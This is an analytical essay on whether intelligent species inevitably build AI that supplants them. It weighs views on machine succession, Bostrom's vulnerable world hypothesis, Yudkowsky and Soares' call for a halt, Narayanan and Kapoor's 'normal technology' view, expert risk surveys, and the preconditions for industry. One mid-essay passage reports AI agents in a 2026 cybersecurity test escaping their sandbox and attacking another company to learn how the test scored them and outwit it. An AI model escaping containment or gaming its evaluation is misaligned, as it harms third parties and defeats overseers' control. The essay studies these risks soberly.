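People who accept the same forecasts can feel very differently about them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the technologist Bill Joy (2000) traced his unease about the coming century to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. He warned that robotics and other new technologies could make humans an endangered species. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends courage and pride. He told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them.

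Patel objected that kinship is little comfort. The Nazis were human too, he said, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Machines can be their makers' descendants whether or not the makers consented to the change or fared well afterward.

Moravec replied that robots would continue humanity. In a 1995 Wired profile, preserved in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents die whether or not they have children, while a species has no fixed lifespan and, on Dick's second premise, might last for millions of years. If its machines pushed it aside early, it could lose that future.

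Taproot Edmonton's *The Pulse* (2023) reported that Sutton called fears of extinction unfounded and predicted "mostly good things". He told Patel that humans should not feel entitled to have things their way just because they were here first, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to want some change, but not to accept every change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind to expect.

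Sutton's strongest reply is that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Kurzweil's version of succession, as Dick describes it, would meet this condition, because willing humans have their brains scanned and go on living as software, with no hostile takeover. If every member of a species did this freely, and the copies were the same people, the species would have changed its form without anyone being enslaved or killed.

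But it is hard to see how succession can be voluntary if it is also inevitable, because those who object cannot prevent it. Moravec was blunter about this than Sutton. Elon University quotes him as saying that progress is "inflicted on people" in the same way as natural evolution.

Inevitable succession is easier to reconcile with consent if consent applies to individuals. Nobody can stop machines from taking the leading role, but each person can decide whether to join them, much as the Amish live in an industrial country without adopting most of its technology. Moravec's plan works like this at first, since nobody has to convert and those who stay keep their pensions. The weakness is that machines would be the stronger party after succession, so a person's refusal would hold only if the machines respected it. Moravec also expected the robot companies to understand human minds well enough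 to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", in which case people's agreement would mean little.

The people who stayed might still live very well. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) summarizes Moravec's forecast as unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure, with humans possibly ending up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. A species that lived like well-kept pets would be neither enslaved nor extinct, so it would be a counterexample to the inevitability claim. But it couldn't remove the machines from power, and its comfort would last only as long as they chose to provide it.

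## The case that the outcome is open

Dick and Sutton expect machines to take the leading role whatever their makers prefer. Other writers think the outcome depends on what the makers do, or doubt that AI would threaten them by default. Nick Bostrom argues that a species can survive dangerous inventions if it governs itself well enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody would survive superhuman AI built with present methods, but that governments can stop anyone from building it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, like Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun before them, see no reason to expect a takeover.

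### Bostrom's "unless"

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Global Policy, 2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humans have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to build. Building one takes scarce materials and a large industrial plant, so only states have done it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept glass, metal and batteries away from everyone. Before physicists did the work, nobody knew whether a bomb would be hard or easy to make.

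His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
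2. **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would help to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's reason for expecting those few. For any action, however self-defeating, he thinks there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action".

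The word "unless" makes this a conditional and not a prophecy. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of devastation is roughly

$$P(\text{development continues}) \times P(\text{no exit} \mid \text{development continues})$$

A species with an 80% chance of continuing to invent and a 50% chance of leaving the default condition in time would face a risk of about 40%. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

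This is close to the default reading of the inevitability claim, that a species meets the predicted end unless it takes unusual steps. Bostrom specifies in advance that those steps must alter at least one of his three parts enough to change the outcome.

However, the hypothesis covers any technology and includes much less severe disasters. Bostrom counts a civilization as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. An engineered virus could do that without any AI, and the survivors could rebuild. Conversely, AI could enslave a species while its economy boomed and its population stayed stable, which would not meet Bostrom's definition. So the hypothesis and the inevitability claim could each be true without the other.

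The third part of the condition also depends on the species, since the range of motives Bostrom describes is recognizably human. A species whose members were as closely related and cooperative as bees in a hive might have no individuals who wanted to destroy everything, in which case it would never have been fully in the default condition. Rival hives could still fight, though, so the species might need global governance as much as humans do.

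A critic can reply that "unless" makes little difference if no species ever gets out. Bostrom's remedies include much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Few governments want to give up that much sovereignty, and few citizens want that much surveillance. A state with such powers could also become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom accepts that these are serious drawbacks but argues that they have to be weighed against the alternative. He doesn't claim that an exit is likely.

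A species that avoided AI rule by submitting to an oppressive police force of its own would still be a counterexample to the inevitability claim. But Bostrom imagines AI screening the video and audio from devices that everyone wears. This would give the machines a great deal of knowledge about everyone and some power over them, which makes it an odd defense against AI unless the machines stay well below the superhuman level.

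There is also no evidence that every species fails to escape the danger. In 1978, the astronomer Carl Sagan considered the idea that all technical civilizations destroy themselves and called such despair "quite premature" (quoted in Nielsen 2023).

### Stopping superhuman AI before anyone builds it

For AI, leaving the default condition might take less surveillance than Bostrom's example suggests. Anyone can own the glass and wire in his example, but training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, which come from a handful of factories and run in data centers that are hard to hide. While that remains true, a government needs to watch only a few buildings rather than every citizen. Yudkowsky and Soares base their policy on this.

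Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a conditional claim: if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, every human will die. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI's abilities won't stop at the human level, and that the goals engineers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. They also argue that engineers can't inspect what a neural network is planning, because they grow it through training instead of designing it part by part.

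Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept the last two steps of the inevitability claim, at least as they apply to elimination, and reject the second. They want an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI, with limits on how much computing power anyone may assemble without supervision. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data center that breaks the limits. The two men's views about what superhuman AI would do are among the darkest, but they would have no reason to write such a book if they believed that an industrial species must build it.

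Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt under an international agreement that would bind China too. Many people consider a halt impossible because countries are competing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This is an objection to one country stopping alone, not to a joint agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that researchers at the leading AI companies had made a similar but milder request, asking governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

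Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what governments believe. If the first country to build superhuman AI gains a lasting advantage, each country does better by building it, whatever its rivals do, and any treaty is under constant strain. But if the AI kills everyone, including the people who built it, no country gains by building it. A government convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have no motive to cheat, though one that saw a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of dominating the world might. Wider belief among the makers in the last two steps of the inevitability claim thus makes them less likely to take the second.

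No such conviction is widespread today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked forecasters when governments would restrict dangerous models, and they disagreed. Those who expected early restrictions cited the AI company Anthropic's decision to withhold a model called Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions thought such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

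A ban would also have to last. The claim allows a few thousand years, so a ban that failed after 30 would not refute it. As hardware and training methods improved, the computing power needed for a dangerous system would probably fall until watching a few buildings was no longer enough. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their prediction concerns present methods, so the ban has to last only until the makers learn to build superhuman AI that they understand, or become wise enough not to build it.

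According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready for it. They accept that humanity will build it, but hope to keep it from enslaving or eliminating us.

Others dispute the "everyone dies" part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilization could collapse without humanity going extinct. People live in many places and rely on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so killing all the survivors would take an additional mechanism. This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI causes a single disaster, such as a war or a blackout. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine a superhuman agent that is still active after the collapse. Such an agent could supply that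 mechanism itself, by hunting survivors down or using up the land and energy they needed, but only if it had a goal incompatible with their survival.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Zador and the AI researcher LeCun argued that people expect an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. They traced the confusion to our primate ancestry, in which intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce. But intelligence serves goals that come from somewhere else. Animals got theirs from natural selection, which favored those that wanted to survive and spread. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need of a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals their makers choose.

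Zador and LeCun argue from other intelligent animals that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that if humans had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation.

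Unlike many arguments about AI, Zador and LeCun's applies to other species almost unchanged, because an AI built by engineers of any species has not spent millions of years competing for food and mates. The exception would be machines that copied themselves and competed for resources over a long period, as Moravec expects them to do in space. Selection would then favor the machines that tried to survive, and they would begin to acquire the evolutionary history that Zador and LeCun consider absent.

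The more immediate problem is that an AI can do harm without any wish to dominate. As the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains, AI systems pursue the goals that humans give them, and may make dangerous or illegal decisions along the way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes what outside investigators found. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. That motive has nothing to do with ruling anyone. (Training may also give a system goals that nobody intended, which would make matters worse.)

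Zador and LeCun could answer that a break-in is a long way from a takeover. Axios reports that OpenAI kept enough control to pause parts of its work. Zador and LeCun could also say that they never denied AI would be dangerous. They expect armies to use it as a weapon, and they say that at worst, superintelligent robots might fight World War III. But they also say that the robots "will remain under our command", and their argument doesn't establish this. It shows that an AI need not want power for its own sake. An AI that wanted something else would still have a reason to resist its makers if they were in the way.

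### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. Their argument doesn't depend on what goals an AI would have. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how people should treat it.

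The prediction rests on a distinction between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to use those products. Researchers can improve a method within months. Adoption takes much longer, because hospitals, banks and armies have to retrain staff, rewrite rules and find out what goes wrong, and they move most slowly where mistakes kill people. Under these conditions, AI is very unlikely to go suddenly from a laboratory to controlling the world.

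Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. They argue that safety depends on how much a system can change in the world, and that people can limit this even if they fail to give the system perfect goals. Companies already restrict the permissions of software and staff, audit what they do, and install fail-safes that shut down a process when something looks wrong. A dangerous system would have to get past these controls, and past defenders who were also using AI. In terms of the four steps, they deny that loss of control is the default.

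The attack on Hugging Face is awkward for this view because it happened during a test, before anyone had adopted the system as a product. Slow adoption can't restrain a machine that acts before its makers deploy it. But the makers learned about a weakness from an accident they could recover from, which is how people made boilers, aircraft and power grids safer. That pattern will continue only if people can also recover from the first serious accident with a more capable system.

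People may also lose control of AI through slow adoption. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy and society, "we are handing over more and more power to it". Society came to depend on the electricity grid over decades, without any machine seeking control, and switching it off today would kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people still run the grid. For AI to remain normal in the same sense, people would have to keep making the important decisions even when machines could make them faster and better.

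Narayanan and Kapoor's view also covers a much shorter period than the inevitability claim. If adoption takes 50 years, or even 200, most of the few thousand years in that claim still lies ahead. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk magazine with researchers from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are far more alarming. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything humans can, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strong against a sudden takeover soon, but it has little bearing on what happens to a species that has had superhuman AI for a thousand years.

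### What AI researchers expect

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In its general question, AI Impacts asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), from a Hungarian financial news site, reports the results, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the 2023 answers to the same question.

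| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses contacted | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 entered the analysis |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion. People guessing a probability favor round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and a modest shift can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, the figure across three wordings was 51%, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

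The sample may be unrepresentative, because nine out of ten people didn't respond and those who did may worry more or less than the rest. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The answers predate the incidents of 2026.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 round framed the question, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and blames some of the misunderstandings on a terse report of the 2022 round. Wording can matter a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive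 to wording, since the average over all three wordings was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general wording alone.

People's probability estimates also don't show what worries them most. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. They asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. The two findings are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

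Surveys of "catastrophe" measure a different risk from enslavement or elimination. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic, and a species could survive many such events.

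Some people inside the AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is much bleaker than 10% with no time limit. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and doesn't call them representative, according to SMARTmania.

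Language models' estimates are probably not independent evidence either. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts.

### From 10% to "near-inevitable"

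All these figures are about humans. AI researchers know how people train neural networks and how AI companies behave, which tells them little about a species with a different body, history and politics. Even so, their answers limit how confident they can be in some readings of the inevitability claim.

The strict reading includes humans, so it can't be more likely than humans meeting the predicted end. The survey question covers a wider range of outcomes than the claim does and has no deadline, so a researcher who answers 10% must, to be consistent, give the strict reading a probability of at most 10%.

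The near-universal reading allows humans to be an exception. But suppose a researcher has no special reason to think they are one, and takes "nearly every species" to mean 95%. If the reading were true, humans would then have a 95% chance of meeting the predicted end, so a researcher who answers 10% can give the reading a probability of at most about 10.5%. In 2023 only about one in 20 respondents gave an answer above 70%, so very few could accept the reading with confidence.

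The surveys can't settle the default reading, because each estimate combines the chance that superhuman AI is built with the chance that it then destroys humanity. One researcher might think that such an AI would have a 90% chance of destroying humanity, but that there is only a 10% chance that governments will let anyone build it. Another might be sure that somebody will build it and see a 9% chance that it destroys humanity. Both would answer 9%. The first largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of the AI but is far more hopeful that governments will stop it from being built, while the second is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

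Researchers' preferences are a little easier to find out. In the 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly than it does now, and just as many preferred a faster pace. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the two figures don't measure a trend. To test the default reading, a survey would have to ask how likely disaster is if nobody takes special precautions, and separately how likely people are to take them.

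## Do intelligence and dexterity lead to industry?

AI researchers' estimates concern a species that already has factories and computers. The inevitability claim starts much earlier, with the premise that any intelligent species able to grasp objects will industrialize. Humans are the only species known to have done this, and it took them a very long time.

### The human timeline

| Event | Approximate years ago | Share of our species' time that had already passed |
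|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | (before our species) |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0% |
| Farming | 11,500 | 96% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 98% |
| Steam engines | 300 | 99.9% |
| Electronic computers | 80 | 99.97% |

A period of "a few thousand years" fits this record only if it is counted from writing or farming. Humans took about 5,000 years to get from writing to computers, which fits well, and more than 11,000 years to get there from farming, which fits if "a few" is read generously. Counting from the origin of the species gives 300,000 years, which is far too long.

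The delay doesn't refute the version of the claim that applies only from industrialization onward, but it needs an explanation. If early humans lacked some mental ability, hands and a large brain are not enough to lead to industry. If they had the ability but something on the planet held them back, industry depends on the planet as well as the species.

### Why farming came so late and then so often

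Farming is the first big hurdle. Foragers who follow their food from place to place can't run foundries, and an industrial society needs many miners, smiths and engineers who eat what other people grow.

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger estimated in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that people invented farming independently about ten times, including in the Near East, northern China, central Mexico and the Andes. In each of the well-understood regions, people started with local plants and had no farming neighbors to copy. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflowers, goosefoot and a native squash about 4,000 years before maize arrived from Mexico.

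Ten separate inventions of farming look like more than luck, but all ten fall within the last 4% of our species' existence. Richerson and colleagues propose that this is because the climate made farming impossible in the last ice age (the end of the Pleistocene) and, in the long run, compulsory in the warm, stable period since then (the Holocene).

Ice cores from Greenland show that the ice-age climate changed sharply over periods ranging from a decade to a thousand years. Off the coast of California, sea temperatures varied by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. The air also held only about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, against about 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less.

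Farming also takes a long time to develop. Even in the Near East, one of the fastest cases, people took about 4,000 years to go from simple foraging to settled farming villages. During the ice age, the climate would have changed several times before they finished.

A cold spell near the end of the ice age provides a partial test. Villagers in the Near East were already harvesting wild wheat and barley when the climate turned cold and erratic again, about 12,900 years ago. They went back to moving around to hunt and gather, and people in the region domesticated these plants only after the climate settled about 1,300 years later. Some archaeologists instead think the hardship pushed people into planting crops. But the ice age had about 15 similar cold spells, and none of the others led to farming.

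The argument that farming then became compulsory relies on competition. Farmers can feed more people from a piece of land than foragers can, so they multiply and push the foragers out or convert them. Richerson and colleagues show how quickly land fills up with the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people per square kilometer, $K$ is the number the land can support, and $r$ is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If $r$ is 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of $K$ reaches 99% of it in about 920 years. This counts against an older theory that humans took tens of thousands of years to fill the world and started farming only when they ran out of room. By this calculation, humans would have run out of room many times during the ice age, so something else must have prevented farming.

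"In the long run" can mean after a very long delay. Foragers in California and Australia had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and used large amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but they did not adopt serious agriculture until rice came from the mainland about 2,500 years ago. A few societies, including one in southern Sweden, gave up farming for several centuries, though this was rare.

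*The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a more recent paper, links the invention of farming to seasonality. Climate may not have been the only condition. Bowles and Choi (2013) argue in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* that farming also required new property rights. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared food widely as they acquired it, and a farmer whose neighbors ate the harvest would have had little reason to sow.

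The climate explanation is weaker for earlier periods. In 2001, the oldest anatomically modern humans seemed to be about 130,000 years old, but the current date is about 300,000. Our species therefore also lived through earlier warm periods, and nobody has found signs of farming in them. Some records suggest that one of these periods had about 10,000 years of stable climate. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the earlier warm periods may have been too short or too variable, but they also think that people at that time were probably not yet capable of developing farming. If so, being *Homo sapiens* was not at first enough to develop it.

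The ten origins are good evidence that modern humans will farm if they get several thousand years of mild, steady weather. They are much weaker evidence about other species, because all ten involved the same species in the same warm period.

### Industry began only once

Industrialization began in Britain in the eighteenth century, and every other industrial country learned it directly or indirectly from Britain. Farming had ten independent origins, but this doesn't make industry ten times less likely to arise, because industry spread much faster. Farming took about 4,000 years to spread from the Near East to Europe's Atlantic coast, which left other regions plenty of time to invent it themselves. Steam engines and factories spread from Britain to Japan in less than 200 years, so we can't tell whether other societies would have industrialized on their own.

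The better evidence that industry was a matter of luck comes from societies that could have industrialized before Britain but didn't. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, points out that the vast majority of farming states never industrialized, including many advanced and powerful ones. About 1,000 years ago, China had printing, burned coal and made iron on a large scale, but no industrial revolution followed.

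Nobody has settled why Britain was different. The essay lists several rival explanations, and each one has different implications for other species.

| Proposed cause | What another species would need |
|---|---|
| Cheap, easily reached coal | A planet with a similar fuel near the surface |
| A large or dense population | Enough food to support one |
| Earlier manufacturing skills, such as casting iron | A long series of earlier inventions |
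| Printing | A cheap way to share ideas among inventors |
| A "culture of improvement" | A society that values tinkering and progress |
| A long period without invasion or civil war | Political and geographical luck |

If coal was the decisive cause, an intelligent species on a planet without coal might never industrialize. If culture was decisive, the outcome might depend on which beliefs happened to spread, though the right beliefs would have many chances to spread in a species with many societies.

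The dispute matters less because industrialization has no deadline. Suppose a world of farming states has a 10% chance of industrializing in each thousand years. Its chance of doing so is about 65% within 10,000 years and over 99.9% within 100,000 years. On these assumptions, industrialization could depend heavily on luck in any particular century and still be almost certain to happen eventually.

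However, farming has to last that long. The Holocene has lasted about 11,600 years, and Richerson and colleagues think the violent climate swings of the ice age are likely to return if current ideas about their causes are right. Global warming might delay this, but they have little confidence that it will. A species whose mild periods all lasted 10,000 years would get several chances to industrialize, but each time it would have to start with whatever skills had survived the harsh climate in between.

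### Can a species lose its technology?

The best-known case of lost technology is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004) concluded in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had probably lost bone tools, warm clothing, fishing spears and several other technologies over about 8,000 years.

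He argued that isolation left them with too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(f, z) + E(f\,\Delta z)$$

where $z$ is a person's skill and $f$ is how much other people copy that person. The first term is positive when learners choose skilled teachers. The second is usually negative for difficult skills, because most copies fall short of the original.

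A large population is more likely to include someone who equals or surpasses the old master and can teach the next generation. If each learner has a 1% chance of doing so, at least one in a group of 1,000 almost certainly will, but in a group of 50 the chance is only about 40%. Over many generations, the small group loses its difficult skills and keeps only the easy ones.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They say that bone points are the only kind of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in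 small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman in the population. When they simulated learning from one parent only, population size no longer affected skill.

Wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex technology, and only two supported a link. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. In a laboratory experiment, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that people who saw only one other person's paper planes built better ones over successive generations, but people who could study several others' did not, perhaps because they had too much to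 remember.

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the loss of technology there did not stop people elsewhere from gaining it. The step to industry only has to happen in one place. The process he describes would be a greater threat to a species that lived only in small groups on scattered islands, since every island might then lose technology as Tasmania did.

### What the planet has to supply

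The amount of oxygen in the air may matter as much as anything the species does. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, argue that a planet can have enough oxygen for intelligent animals but too little for fire. (A technosphere is technology on a planetary scale.)

Balbi and Frank's argument starts from metals. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and for most of history people reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal in air. Experiments with burning paper show that fire needs air with at least 16% oxygen, rarely catches below 18.5%, and catches reliably only above 20%. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) also puts the minimum at 16%. Earth's air has 21% oxygen, and Balbi and Frank take about 18% as the practical limit for open-air fire.

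Animals can manage with less. Balbi and Frank cite estimates that an animal the size of the smallest mammals probably needs about 12% oxygen. A planet with 15% might therefore have intelligent, dexterous animals that could never light a fire or smelt iron. Earth's own oxygen level may have been this low for tens of millions of years, around 200 million years ago.

A species without fire could still hammer pieces of naturally pure copper into shape without heating them, though these are scarce. Balbi and Frank also mention other heat sources, including focused sunlight, heat from inside the planet and even natural nuclear reactions. But sunlight isn't available at night and volcanic heat is only available in certain places, whereas people can make a fire almost anywhere and carry it with them. The 18% limit also comes from tests in Earth-like air, so it might be different on a planet with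 other gases or a different air pressure. The argument shows that industry would be much harder without fire, but doesn't quite rule it out.

Fire also needs dry land. An intelligent species could evolve in water, but nothing like a campfire will burn there. Sea creatures might work metal on the shore, much as human divers work on the seabed, but humans built their diving equipment with tools they had already made on land. A planet covered by a deep ocean would have no shore.

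Industry also depends on concentrated ores. Ordinary rock contains less than 0.01% copper, and modern mines usually dig ore with around 100 times as much. Geological processes, such as hot water moving through rock, concentrate metals over millions of years in places where miners can reach them. A planet where this rarely happened could have almost no metal worth mining, even if it had plenty in total.

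Fuel is a more flexible requirement. Coal let Britain industrialize without cutting down all its forests, but many early factories ran on water power, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. A species without coal could probably build mills and furnaces. Expanding its industry would be difficult, because trees grow slowly and compete with crops for land.

Nobody knows how many inhabited planets meet all these conditions. A defender of the claim could limit it to species with suitable air, land, ores and fuel. This would make the first step more plausible, but the claim would no longer apply to every intelligent, dexterous species.

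### Octopuses, dolphins and crows

Octopuses are both clever and dexterous. They have eight flexible arms with hundreds of suckers and can open jars, and some carry coconut shells around to hide in. But most species live for only a year or two, mostly alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she can't teach her young and each generation has to start again.

Dolphins have the opposite problem. They have large brains, long lives and complicated societies. Some of those in Shark Bay, Australia, carry sponges on their beaks for protection while searching the seabed for food, and calves learn this from their mothers. But dolphins can't tie a knot or swing a hammer with their flippers, and even with hands they couldn't light a fire in the sea.

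Crows, octopuses and dolphins all have some intelligence and some ability to handle objects, but none has come close to metalworking. New Caledonian crows live on land, in air with plenty of oxygen, and make hooked tools out of twigs using a beak, two feet and a brain that weighs less than 10 grams.

A defender can fairly reply that these animals are not intelligent or dexterous enough to count, but then has to define "enough" without mentioning industry. If "intelligent enough" means "intelligent enough to industrialize", the first step is true by definition and contains no information about the world.

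Neanderthals are harder for a defender of the claim to explain. They had brains about as large as ours, skilled hands, stone tools and fire. The species lasted more than 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago without farming. If Neanderthals count as intelligent and dexterous, they refute the strict reading of the claim. They are weaker evidence against the near-universal reading, because they lived mostly in ice-age climates and our own species may have driven them out before conditions improved.

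Besides intelligence and dexterity, industry seems to require the ability to cooperate and learn in large groups. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd argue that humans first evolved the capacity to build on what earlier generations had learned, and that this led to larger and more cooperative societies. Chimpanzees have hands and use tools, but Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, notes that they rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. He thinks clever animals are better at cheating one another, so their groups have to stay small.

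Miles calls human-level intelligence a one-in-a-billion event, because only one of more than a billion animal species has reached it. This figure is a count of Earth's species, not a measured probability, and how rarely such intelligence evolves is outside the claim. His argument that complex reasoning can't develop without large cooperative groups is more relevant. If so, any species as intelligent as humans already cooperates on a large scale, which makes industry a smaller step than it seems. But if a long-lived, solitary animal like an octopus could become as intelligent as a human, its species might solve the same problems again in every generation for millions of years.

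### How likely is the step?

Intelligence and dexterity would probably lead to industry in a species like ours, which lives on land, cooperates in large groups, builds on what its ancestors learned, and has a planet with enough oxygen, ore and fuel. Given a long enough period of mild climate, such a species would very probably start farming, as humans did in about ten places. Industry is less certain because it has only one known origin, but competing farming states can keep trying for a long time. A probability of 80% or 90% seems reasonable, though nobody can calculate one from a single case. The species would mainly fail to industrialize if it died out first, if the mild climate ended too soon, or if its culture stayed content with farming.

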